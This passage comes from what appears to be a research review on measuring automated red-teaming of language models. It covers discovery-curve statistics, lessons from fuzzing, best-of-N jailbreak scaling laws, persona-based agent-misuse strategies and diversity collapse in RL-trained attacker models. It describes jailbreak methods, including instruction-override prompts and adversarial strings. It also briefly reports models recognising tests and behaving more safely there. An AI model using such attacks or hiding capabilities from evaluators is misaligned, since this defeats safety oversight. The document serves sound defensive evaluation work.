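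The estimates can also miss a rare family completely. In the five-family example, there is a 37% chance that the rarest family is still missing after 1,000 prompts. By then the other four have almost always appeared several times each, so f₁ is zero. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new family is then zero, and so is the Chao1 estimate of the number of unseen families.

Good–Turing's error can be large compared with the small risks developers often care about. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) shows that the worst-case mean squared error is about 0.608/n, where n is the number of successes. The typical error in the worst case, which is the square root of that figure, is 5.5 percentage points after 200 successes and 0.8 points after 10,000. An estimate of zero after 10,000 successes is therefore weak evidence that the true chance is below one in a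 million.

Predictions far beyond the existing data are even less reliable. The classical formula for the number of new families in the next t × n successes is f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …, where fₖ is the number of families seen k times. If the tester with 200 successes wants a prediction for the next 2,000, t is 10. The four families seen once add 40, the two seen twice subtract 200, and a single family seen ten times subtracts ten billion. Smoothed versions of the formula shrink the later terms to keep the prediction reasonable, but the prediction then depends on the amount of shrinkage. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* extrapolates from 100,000 queries to 100 times as many, so its totals rely heavily on the choice of smoothing.

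These calculations cover only what the generator can produce. A family with probability zero adds nothing to S(n), f₁ or f₂, even if another attacker could find it easily. The calculations also assume that the generator and target stay the same. Retraining the target or switching to another search method changes the probabilities, so the tester has to start a new count.

Many automated attackers use earlier results to choose the next prompt, which breaks the assumption that the generator stays fixed during a run. Software testers have faced the same problem. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, proposed treating a fuzzer's inputs as individual animals and the program behaviours they trigger as species, so that testers could use ecologists' estimation methods. He tried this with AFL, a fuzzer that keeps and alters inputs that reach new parts of a program. In runs totalling 8.2 months on six programs,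 the estimates had reasonably low bias and improved as the runs went on, even though AFL adapts. But Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, cite later work by Böhme and others that found existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs with this type of fuzzer.

### Evidence from software testing

Fuzzing is the closest field with a lot of data on discovery. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports an analysis of more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. It found that twice as many machines can find the same bugs in half the time. Finding additional bugs in a fixed time takes far more machines, and each new bug may require doubling the number again.

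One of Böhme and Falk's benchmarks has 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability. They plotted the number of additional vulnerabilities found against the logarithm of the number of machines, and a straight line explained 97% and 99% of the variation in the two sets of runs. They simulated the extra machines by dividing the times in existing records by two, four, eight and so on, which assumes that all machines share their discoveries instantly and without overhead.

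They illustrate the law with an imaginary case in which Google runs 25,000 machines and stops finding bugs. Google then runs 100 times as many, or 2.5 million, for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with 250 million machines, 100 times as many as Google used that month, would find at most five more in a month.

The formula for S(n) explains this if bug probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling of n then puts roughly the same number of additional bugs above the 1/n line, just as each tenfold increase adds about one family in the five-family example. In Lohn and Jackson's model this corresponds to an α of exactly 1, the boundary between curves that level off and curves that don't. Böhme and Falk found the same straight lines in simulations with such probabilities, but they acknowledge that the law fails if all bugs are equally likely or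 only one remains.

Some of their results departed from the straight line. When they ran AFL on six programs, the number of useful inputs it found followed the line for three and fell below it for the other three. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more of the program than eight. On the software library libxml2, progress suddenly sped up. A three-month run showed two straight phases with different slopes, so a tester who extrapolated from the first would have underestimated later progress.

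*UniFuzz* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) challenges the assumption that extra machines can at best match a longer run on one machine. The system assigns work centrally so that machines don't repeat one another's tests. On 12 programs, with up to 128 processor cores, speed could increase more than in proportion to the number of cores. This is evidence that coordination matters, but it doesn't overturn the exponential growth in the computing power needed to find new bugs. If doubling the cores effectively tripled the number of inputs, each doubling would find more bugs than if it only doubled the inputs, but finding that many again would still take another doubling.

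Böhme and Falk also found that coordination between fuzzers matters. In a preliminary test, 32 adaptive fuzzers that didn't share their discoveries did little better than 32 non-adaptive ones.

### Bursts of discovery in OSS-Fuzz

Google's OSS-Fuzz service repeatedly tests important open-source software. Shirai and colleagues studied about 1.12 million of its sessions across 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects. That share fell to 20% in the second session and below 5% by the 26th, then stayed near a median of 2.19%, even after thousands of sessions.

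This looks like a steep early decline followed by a long tail, but the software was changing throughout. Shirai and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 77% of the bugs found by fuzzing came from recent code changes. Many of the later discoveries are therefore probably new bugs rather than old ones the fuzzer had missed. OSS-Fuzz shows that continued testing is useful when the target keeps changing, but not how long a search of an unchanged target would stay productive.

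*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bugs in 316 projects and found that discoveries often came in bursts separated by slow periods. A fixed generator can produce small clusters of discoveries by chance, but its expected curve of cumulative discoveries has no jumps.

One possible cause of bursts is a fuzz blocker, a bug that the fuzzer hits so often that it rarely reaches the code behind it. OSS-Fuzz labelled 1,773 of the 16,211 bugs it checked as blockers. Until developers fix a blocker, the fuzzer has a near-zero chance of finding the bugs behind it, and the discovery curve can look flat. After the fix, that chance rises and discovery can speed up again.

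### How well the comparison fits prompts

A prompt generator resembles a fuzzer in the ways that matter most for S(n). Both produce many inputs with little effort, and both hit some failures far more often than others. So the general prediction should also apply to prompt generators. If the generator stays the same, it will repeat known attacks easily but need more and more prompts to find rarer families.

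The specific rate of one discovery per doubling may not carry over from fuzzing. It depends on how the probabilities are spread, which nobody has measured well for attack families. A language model may put nearly all of its probability on a few familiar methods, in which case its discovery curve would flatten much sooner than a fuzzer's.

Fuzzers also measure progress better. AFL detects when an input reaches new code, even if nothing crashes, but prompt testers have no equally clear measure of how much of a language model's behaviour their prompts have reached. Crashes are also easier to confirm than successful prompts, since both the judge's verdict and the assignment to a family can be wrong. Even so, Ding and Le Goues classed 13% of their bugs as flaky, meaning that the same input didn't reliably reproduce them.

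### When a falling chance still leads to discovery

With a fixed generator, every family that has any probability at all will eventually turn up. This is less certain if the chance of finding it falls over time, for example because the attacker concentrates more and more on other families. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, give a condition under which discovery is still certain. (A Stackelberg model is a game in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds, but this result doesn't depend on the game.)

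Let qₜ be the lowest possible chance of discovering a particular attack in round t, given that testing has not found it yet. The chance that the attack is still undiscovered after n rounds is at most:

(1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ) ≤ exp(−(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ))

If the sum of the chances grows without limit, the right-hand side goes to zero and discovery is eventually certain. This holds even if the individual chances shrink towards zero, as long as they shrink slowly enough for the sum to keep growing without limit.

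Suppose the chance of finding a particular attack in round t is 1/t, starting from round 2. The sum of these chances grows without limit, and the chance that the attack is still undiscovered after n rounds is 1/n, or 0.1% after 1,000 rounds. If the chance is 1/t² instead, the sum stays finite, and there is a 50% chance that testing never finds the attack. Even in the 1/t case, where testing is certain to find the attack eventually, the average wait is infinite, so that certainty may be of little use to a developer with a deadline.

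Majumdar and Chavan apply the condition to fixing attacks as well as finding them. They assume that developers fix each reported attack by the next round and that later updates never undo the fix. Both assumptions are strong, and Majumdar and Chavan themselves cite evidence that further training can weaken a model's safeguards.

Fixes that block whole families of attacks greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks in ten equal families, and each test finds one of the 1,000 at random. Blocking all of them takes about 7,500 tests on average if each fix blocks only the attack found, but about 29 if each fix blocks that attack's whole family.

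The guarantee is also weaker if the set of possible attacks keeps growing, for example because models accept longer inputs. In that case, even if testing eventually finds and fixes each attack, there may always be another one still open.

### What a flat curve means for risk

A flat curve is evidence that this generator will rarely produce a new family against this target, at least by the tester's counting rule, and a good reason to stop running the same search. How much it shows about remaining risk depends on how long it has been flat and who will attack the system.

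A short run of prompts without a new discovery is weak evidence that nothing is left to find. In the five-family example, a tester who has found four families after 1,000 prompts has a 61% chance of finding nothing new in the next 500, even though a fifth family exists.

A longer run can put a limit on how common a missing family is. If a particular family never appears in 10,000 independent prompts, the tester can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3 in 10,000. But if a service received a million prompts a day from the same distribution, that limit would still allow about 300 attacks from that family each day. The limit also applies to one family at a time, so many rare families could together pose a larger risk.

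*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a way to bound the chance of any error when a test campaign has found none. The tester classifies every behaviour seen, including harmless ones. Any error would be a new behaviour, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of seeing a new behaviour is also an upper bound on the chance of an error. For a language model, this would require a reliable way to classify ordinary replies as well as harmful ones, and any inaccuracy in the estimate would still affect the bound.

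These limits do not apply to an attacker who uses a different method. A family that the tester's generator produces once in a billion prompts may be the first thing a human expert tries. The limits also do not account for severity, and one rare failure can do more harm than thousands of common ones.

The target model may also behave differently outside the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a target behaves more safely because it recognises the test, this can flatten the discovery curve, but the effect disappears once the model is in use.

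## Repeated attempts at the same goal

The simplest way to generate more prompts is to make many randomly varied copies of one request. A program makes small surface changes to the text but leaves the request readable, so it can produce as many copies as the tester wants with very little computation. Researchers call this best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of copies, and count the goal as reached if any copy draws a harmful reply. The ASR, here the share of goals reached, can rise but not fall as N grows, even though every copy belongs to the same attack family.

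### A power law in the number of attempts

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues sent leading models of the time up to 10,000 varied copies of each of 159 harmful requests. When they sent each request once, unaltered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of them. With 100 copies of each, at least one copy succeeded for 41% of the requests, and with 10,000 copies this rose to 78%. On the Claude and GPT models, the first 100 copies accounted for 53–71% of the successes achieved with 10,000. A run with 100 copies per request cost $9 on GPT-4o and succeeded for half the requests.

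The results roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The constant a sets the starting level, and b sets how quickly success improves. Once most goals have been reached, −log(ASR) is close to the share of goals still unreached, so each tenfold increase in N divides that share by about the same factor. Fitting the law to the two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a b of about 0.28 and estimated ASRs of 62% at 1,000 copies and 88% at 100,000.

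Hughes and colleagues also used the power law to predict the ASR at 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000 attempts on text requests, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. But the forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR, and GPT-4o's ASR rose slightly faster than a power law predicts.

### Why unequal goals produce a power law

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this result is puzzling. If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. They re-examined the data from Hughes and colleagues and found that each goal followed the exponential curve, and only the average over goals followed the power law.

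The explanation is that the goals differ enormously in difficulty. Suppose a tester has two goals, one with a single-attempt success rate of 0.1 and the other with a rate of 0.001, and uses the same attack family for both:

| Attempts per goal (N) | Easier goal reached | Harder goal reached | Average success | Attack families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 1 |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% | 1 |
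| 100 | over 99.9% | 10% | 55% | 1 |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 63% | 82% | 1 |

Nearly all the improvement up to N = 10 comes from the easier goal, and nearly all the improvement after N = 100 comes from the harder one. With many goals of widely varying difficulty, the average keeps rising slowly long after the easy goals have been achieved, because further attempts keep bringing harder goals within reach. The average has the same form as the previous section's formula for discovering families, with goals in place of families. A tester who watched only the average would see it rise from 5% to 82% and might conclude that the search was productive, even though the search found one attack family at the start and never found another.

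Unequal difficulty doesn't always produce a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the share of goals with a success rate below x shrinks in proportion to x^b as x approaches zero. If b is 0.3, for example, dividing x by ten halves that share. After N attempts, the unreached goals are roughly those with a success rate below 1/N, so making ten times as many attempts also halves the unreached share.

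This explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the original data, where its share of unreached goals fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that at least one attempt on this model had succeeded for every request, so it had no group of nearly impossible goals to slow the average decline.

It also suggests a better way to forecast the curve, by estimating how success rates are distributed across goals and calculating the curve from that distribution. On simulated data with a known true exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a line to the curve, and it needed 100 to 10,000 times less computing for the same accuracy.

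### The 2026 dispute over the hardest goals

The shape of the curve at large N therefore depends on how common nearly impossible goals are. These goals are also the hardest to measure, because 100 attempts at a goal with a success rate of one in 10,000 will usually all fail, just as they would if the goal were impossible.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Close to zero it has the shape that Schaeffer and colleagues require, so it leads to a power law with a fixed exponent:

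ASR at N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

A larger α means that the unreached share shrinks faster, although Feng and colleagues state the opposite at one point, contradicting their own formula. To forecast the unreached share after N attempts, they multiply the share after n attempts by (n/N)^α. If 40% of goals remain unreached after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% should remain after 1,000.

They tested this on 159 requests with every combination of three attacks, two target models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which uses each goal's observed success rate directly, was off by 12.04 points because it assigns zero chance of success to any goal that failed all 100 attempts. Nine of the more accurate method's 12 predictions were below the true value and two were above it,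 so success may rise somewhat faster than a power law.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack changes the law itself. They sampled models repeatedly, with and without adding an optimised string of text to the request. (They call this prompt injection, although here the attacker is the user.) Without the string, or with a weak one, they found a power law. With a strong one, the unreached share shrank by an extra exponential factor:

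unreached share ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

In their explanation, μ depends on the safest goals. If some goals are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law continues. If the attack has some minimum chance of success on even the safest goal, μ is above zero and the exponential factor eventually dominates. The exponential effect was clear on the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law under attack.

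Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed exponent and the change of law. In Biroli's model, each request has a baseline level of safety, and each random variation of it puts a barrier of random height in the way of a harmful reply. Success rates across requests are then approximately log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This distribution includes nearly impossible goals, but as success rates approach zero, goals become rarer faster than in a Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps growing with N. The measured exponent was 0.1 at N = 2 and above 2 by the time N was between 100 and 1,000. Ten times as many attempts cut the share of unreached goals by about a fifth at an exponent of 0.1 and by 99% at an exponent of 2.

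Biroli attributes the exponential crossover to the limited number of requests in a benchmark. Any finite list has a hardest goal, and once the attack has reached all the others, the average follows that goal's exponential curve. The two-goal example shows the same effect, with the unreached share falling from 18% at 1,000 attempts to 0.002% at 10,000. When Biroli drew random subsets of the requests, each subset followed the general curve until its hardest request dominated the average, which happened at larger N in larger subsets. This is good evidence that the size of the list caused the crossover in these data. But Biroli did not test optimised strings like those used by Halder and colleagues, so their result could still have another cause. The two explanations are hard to tell apart on a fixed list of requests, because a stronger attack raises the success rate of the hardest goal and so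 makes the crossover happen earlier in either case.

### How strong Biroli's evidence is

Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Two instruction-tuned Qwen models received 400 harmful requests each, and the other three models received 100. In the main test, Biroli fitted the statistical model to results from up to 100 variations of each request, then used it to predict the results of a separate run with 10,000 variations on the two Qwen models only. The predicted unreached share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both. The Beta distribution of Feng and colleagues, fitted to the same data, was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

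The log-normal model was also more accurate than a plain power law when Biroli changed the judge. Across three ways of labelling the replies, its typical error never exceeded a factor of about 1.2, while the power law's ranged from a factor of 1.4 to 20.

However, the judge used for the main results often marked harmless replies as harmful. It marked 4.4% of replies as harmful, while a stricter judge marked 0.3%. In a blind audit of replies from the smaller Qwen model, human reviewers found that only 14% of the replies marked by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those marked by the stricter one.

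False successes can change the curve's shape as well as its height. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of replies, an unreachable goal has a 63% chance of being recorded as a success within 100 attempts, and this is almost certain within 1,000. Such errors give every goal a minimum success rate, which is the condition for an exponential crossover. Under the main judge, the hardest request for the smaller Qwen model appeared to succeed about 90 times in 10,000, and the crossover came at around 100 attempts. Under the stricter judge, the crossover is at about 20,000 attempts, according to Biroli's model. Judge errors may therefore be much of the reason the crossover came so early under the main judge.

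Most of the experiments also added noise to the numerical representation of the text that the model receives, which an outside attacker can't do. Biroli repeated the analysis on one model with ordinary text changes and found that the same general form fitted, but with different parameters and only up to 100 variations.

### What the different laws imply for risk

The choice of law makes little difference over short distances and a lot over long ones. Suppose that 20% of goals remain unreached after 100 attempts each, and that three forecasters assume different laws from there:

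| Assumed law | Unreached at N = 1,000 | Unreached at N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a fixed exponent of 0.5 | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Exponent starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.3 with each tenfold increase in N | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Power law with an exponent of 0.5 and an extra factor of e^(−0.001N) | 2.6% | 0.0001% |

The rates of change are invented, but the pattern is general. If the exponent does drift upwards, a developer who extrapolates a fixed power law will overestimate how many goals withstand a persistent attacker. The low forecasts of attack success by Hughes and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues both err in this direction. If Halder and colleagues are right, the error could be much larger for a weak model under a strong attack. An exponential curve fitted to a short benchmark has the opposite problem. It implies that attacks will soon succeed on every goal, but the benchmark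 may have left out the harder ones.

Feng and colleagues' method looks good enough for forecasts over a factor of ten. Over a factor of 100, the evidence favours Biroli's method, at least for small open models. Nobody has tested either on a goal much harder than those in the benchmarks. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, who measure effort in computing power, fit a saturating exponential instead, so the field hasn't settled on a standard curve.

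A developer may care more about one very dangerous request than about the average. In that case, it is better to use attempts to estimate that request's own success rate than to forecast the average. Feng and colleagues also caution that their fitted values are specific to the requests, attack and judge they used. Replacing easy requests with hard ones would change the exponent even if the model stayed the same.

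Allowing repeated attempts can also change which attack does better. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that an attack using a trained generator of adversarial strings beat random variation on the first attempt, but random variation had overtaken it by the fifteenth. At 1,000 attempts, one of the judges put the ASR at 75% for the trained generator and 93% for random variation. A single-attempt test would therefore have given the wrong ranking for an attacker willing to keep trying.

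### Trying different strategies for one goal

A tester can also make each attempt follow a different plan. In *Helpful to a Fault*, which tests whether AI agents will help with illegal or harmful tasks, a language model writes up to ten strategies for each goal. Each strategy has a harmless-looking persona and splits the task into steps. An attacker model then follows the strategy for up to ten turns of conversation. If the agent completes every step, the strategy succeeds and testing of that goal stops.

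Restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD) is the area under the study's discovery curve D(s), the share of goals reached within the first s strategies:

RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(S)

S is the maximum number of strategies, which was ten in the main tests. RMJD ranges from 0, if no strategy succeeds, to S, if the first strategy always succeeds. Suppose S is ten and the attacker reaches half of the goals against each of two agents. If every success against the first agent comes on the first strategy and every success against the second comes on the tenth, their RMJDs are 5 and 0.5. Both agents have a final ASR of 50%, but the first is much easier to misuse.

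The main experiment used 44 harmful tasks in four wordings each, for 176 cases. By RMJD, Qwen3-Next was the easiest agent to misuse, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their final attack success rates in English followed the same order, at about 85%, 68%, 60%, 44% and 29%. RMJD would matter more for ranking agents with similar final rates.

The later strategies among the ten added less than the earlier ones. The study also scored how much of each harmful task the agent carried out, from 0 to 100, and kept the best score from any strategy. Going from five strategies to ten raised the average by only 3.3 to 4.9 points, depending on the agent. The quality of the strategies made a bigger difference. In a setup that already used a weaker attacker and weaker judges, replacing the model that wrote the strategies with a weaker one lowered the average score against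 Qwen3-Next from about 70 to 59, with the same number of strategies.

The team also ran the attacks in seven languages and compared the chance that the next strategy would succeed after all earlier ones had failed. That chance was higher than in English for Gemini 3 Flash in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, and lower for Qwen3-Next in Hindi and Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. So less widely used languages did not consistently make agents easier to misuse, although earlier studies had found that they did for chatbots.

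Pooling the languages had a much larger effect. On GPT-5.1, the ASR was 44% in English and 53% in Hindi, the most successful single language, but 77% when a success in any of the seven languages counted. This may partly reflect gaps in the agent's safeguards that differ between languages. But pooling also raised the maximum number of attempts per case from ten to 70, which probably accounts for some of the increase. The study has no English-only run of 70 attempts for comparison.

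RMJD measures how soon an attack achieves a goal, not how many different ways there are to achieve it. All ten strategies use a persona and a series of steps, so a tester who defines families broadly would count them as one. Testing also stops at the first success, so a second, quite different strategy that would also have worked is never tried.

### What attempts at a fixed goal can reveal

Repeated attempts are a good way to measure how likely an attack is to reach a particular goal, including goals that look safe after one attempt. They also show which goals are hard to reach. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts each needed and found that the rankings mostly agreed between models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. A request that still fails after thousands of attempts on one model is therefore likely to be among the harder ones on another.

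A developer who collected thousands of successful copies would learn that the target is sensitive to small changes, but would have few clues about which other methods might work. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again, the prompts drew harmful replies only about 30% of the time on average. The team found no significant connection between the type of variation and the content of the request. When they showed the target models lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts, the models couldn't describe any difference between them. Hughes and colleagues concluded that the method exploits randomness in the system and does not discover reliable patterns.

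Variation helps within these limits. With 500 attempts, varied copies reached at least 3.5 times as many goals as resending the unaltered request. Biroli also shows mathematically that, for a fixed total number of replies, asking for one reply to each of many copies is at least as effective as asking for several replies to each of fewer copies. If a copy has a low chance of working, further replies to it are mostly wasted.

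Forecasting can leave more attempts for other methods. Feng and colleagues made useful predictions for 1,000 attempts from 100, and their average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points when they used 40 requests instead of 159. Adding a different method can then achieve the same success rate with fewer attempts than a longer run. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 varied copies per request to reach 74% of the goals on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they combined the copies with a second attack method, which reached 6.3% of the goals by itself, they needed 274 copies to match that rate.

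## Why trained attackers repeat themselves, and rewards that counter it

Unlike random variation, reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker model after each batch of prompts so that it writes more prompts like the ones that worked. This can raise the attack success rate (ASR) sharply, but it also tends to cause mode collapse, in which the attacker settles on a few outputs that reliably earn reward. For example, the chatbot attacker from 2022 put the word "invisible" into most of its questions.

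### How a reward for success narrows the attacks

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the usual training objective as the average of:

R(y) − β × KL

R(y) is the judge's score for how harmful the target's reply y is. KL measures how far the attacker has moved from its starting model. This penalty, weighted by β, keeps the prompts close to natural language. Neither term depends on what the attacker has already tried, so the hundredth copy of a working attack gets the same reward as the first.

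Many recent systems use a training method called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of attacks on one goal, and each attack gets an "advantage" that compares its reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose an attacker writes 16 attacks and four succeed, all using the same fictional framing. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of +1.73, and each failure gets −0.58. The update then makes the fictional framing more likely and everything else less likely, including methods that might have worked on a second try.

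This can compound quickly. In a simplified model, an attacker starts by using methods A and B equally often. A succeeds in 30% of attempts and B in 20%. Each round of training multiplies each method's share by its success rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. After ten rounds, A's share is 98% and the ASR has risen from 25% to almost 30%. B still succeeds in 20% of attempts, but the attacker now uses it only about once in 59 prompts. A method that was already rare could become too rare to find, so the trained attacker's discovery curve flattens sooner than the untrained one's.

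A larger β slows this by keeping the attacker closer to its original model. Hong and colleagues found that it also makes the attacks much less effective, since the original model may not be good at attacking.

### Untrained attackers repeat themselves too

Even a model with no attack training writes a narrow range of attacks. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured the embedding distance between attacks written by a Qwen2.5-14B model before any attack training. The mean distance was 0.211 for attacks with the same goal and 0.232 for attacks with different goals, so changing the goal made the attacks only about 10% more different.

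The instructions let the model choose its strategy. In tests before training in Tava's three main runs, the attacker succeeded only 20 times. Thirteen of the successful prompts asked for the content in another form, and six tried to override the target's instructions.

Earlier training probably explains part of this. Developers usually train chat models on human preferences, and Tava cites research showing that such training reduces the variety of a model's output. Tava also cites a related finding that, after reinforcement learning, reasoning models solve more problems than the models they started from when given few attempts, but fewer when given many.

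In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) found a similar but mild trade-off for attackers. Their best trained attacker succeeded in 85% of attempts on the kinds of goals it had trained on, while Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from, succeeded in 34%. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse on average. But among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to produce more diverse attacks.

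### Three training runs that narrowed

The most detailed record of the narrowing comes from Tava, who trained a Qwen2.5-14B attacker against the small model Phi-4-mini in three separate runs. In each attacker update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 goals, a classifier judged the target's replies, and GRPO rewarded only success. After every second attacker update, Tava also trained the target to refuse attacks that had worked. Each run had 24 attacker updates, for a total of 110,592 training attacks across the three runs.

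After each attacker update, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other goals. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) compares how spread out these attacks are with how spread out they were before training:

ADR = Σ d(goal, now) / Σ d(goal, before training)

Here d is the mean embedding distance over all pairs of valid attacks on one goal, and the sums run over the goals. An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were originally. In the second run, the mean distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 by the last update, which gives an ADR of 0.60.

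Tava decided in advance to call diversity reduced if ADR and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 and the attacks had become more successful. No run met this standard at the checks after four and eight rounds, although one missed by only 0.004. At the final check, after 12 rounds, all three did, with ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The share of goals where the first attack succeeded against the original target had risen from 4%, 0% and 0% to 85%, 58% and 77%.

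Diversity didn't fall steadily. In the first run, ADR rose to 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In the second, it reached 1.66 after two updates, and in the third it started at 1.01 and then fell. Some of this is noise, since the runs differed far more in the first few updates than in the last few. But in a later run with the same set-up, ADR was still 1.11 after eight updates, when at least one of eight attacks succeeded on 92% of the goals. Stopping there would have given a developer a much more effective attacker with no measured loss of diversity.

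The size of the final decline is less certain than the similar results of the three runs make it seem. All three runs used the same 26 goals, one of which had too few valid attacks to compare, so their agreement is weak evidence about other goals. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing the results. The plan allowed for more rounds, but after the 22nd update, when the confidence intervals in all three runs were below 0.75, Tava decided to end training at the 24th, partly for budget reasons. ADR sometimes recovered, as in the first run, where it rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates, so stopping at a low point can exaggerate the decline. The final check used newly generated attacks, but 47–74% of their texts were the same as in the previous test.

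### Where the narrowing arises

Tava's second study tests which step of the training loop causes the narrowing. It runs three versions of the experiment from the same starting models and random seed. The first uses the original procedure, the second never trains the target, and the third halves the attacker's learning rate so each update changes the attacker less.

| | Original procedure | Target never trained | Half learning rate |
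|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Successful test attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |
| Training attacks with the commonest opening, updates 21–24 | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |

The attacker narrowed to fewer methods soonest when the target was untrained, so the narrowing does not seem to be caused by the target learning to block the other methods. Training the target delayed the narrowing by about six updates, and the lower learning rate delayed it further.

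According to Tava, the repetition probably starts between the judge's verdict and the attacker's next batch. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, successful attacks were more similar to one another than valid attacks were overall, so rewarding success favoured a narrower set of attacks from the first update. An attack was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack on the same goal in the previous batch had succeeded.

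By the end of the original procedure, more than four in five attacks began with the same four words. Over the last six updates, attacks with this opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for attacks with other openings. As in the example with methods A and B, the attacker had largely stopped using alternatives that worked almost as well.

A check on wording alone would have missed the change, because attacks on the same goal shared very few three-word sequences before training and that overlap hardly changed. A count of families could also have missed it, because in one of the earlier runs the mix of families became more balanced while attacks within the same family became much more alike.

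These results fit the explanation that reward reinforces whatever already works, but they don't prove it. Tava didn't try a different reward or measure whether an update made particular attacks more likely. In the three earlier runs, a family's overrepresentation among the successes barely predicted whether its share would grow in the next batch. Each version also ran only once. The first two versions were identical until after the second update, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16 at that point. The gap at the twelfth update was much larger, at 0.39, so it looks fairly safe to conclude that narrowing doesn't require a changing target, but not to rely on the exact delay.

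### Paying for novelty

Hong and colleagues add two kinds of term to the objective:

R(y) − β × KL − λ × log π(x) + Σ λᵢ Bᵢ(x)

The third term is an entropy bonus. π(x) is the attacker's probability of writing prompt x, so unlikely prompts earn more. This makes the attacker more random, but it can still be random among a small set of prompts it has used many times. The novelty terms Bᵢ compare each prompt with everything the attacker has written during training:

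B₁(x) = −(overlap in word sequences with earlier prompts)

B₂(x) = −Σ cosine similarity to each earlier prompt

An attack now earns less reward each time the attacker repeats it, so the attacker has to keep finding new attacks. Hong and colleagues call this approach curiosity-driven red teaming, after a method that rewards game-playing programs for reaching unfamiliar situations.

In the first test, a small GPT-2 attacker added a few words to shortened film reviews to make another GPT-2 continue them with toxic text. The novelty rewards made the prompts much more varied and left the share of toxic replies about the same. In tests on models that follow instructions, the share of toxic replies also rose, perhaps because the attacker explored more before settling. Another method, which rewarded varied replies from the target, did not produce varied prompts.

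Hong and colleagues measured diversity by word overlap and embedding distance, the same two things they rewarded. Their results therefore show that the attacker learned to vary its prompts on those measures, but not that it found more attack families.

*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on similarity to past prompts encourage diversity at first but become less effective as training goes on. One reason may be that B₂ adds up similarity to the whole history and ignores whether any single earlier prompt was nearly identical. Suppose the history contains nine copies of one attack and one copy of an unrelated attack. Repeating the unrelated attack gives a total similarity of 1. A new prompt with a similarity of 0.3 to each of the nine copies gives 2.7, so the exact repeat earns the higher novelty reward.

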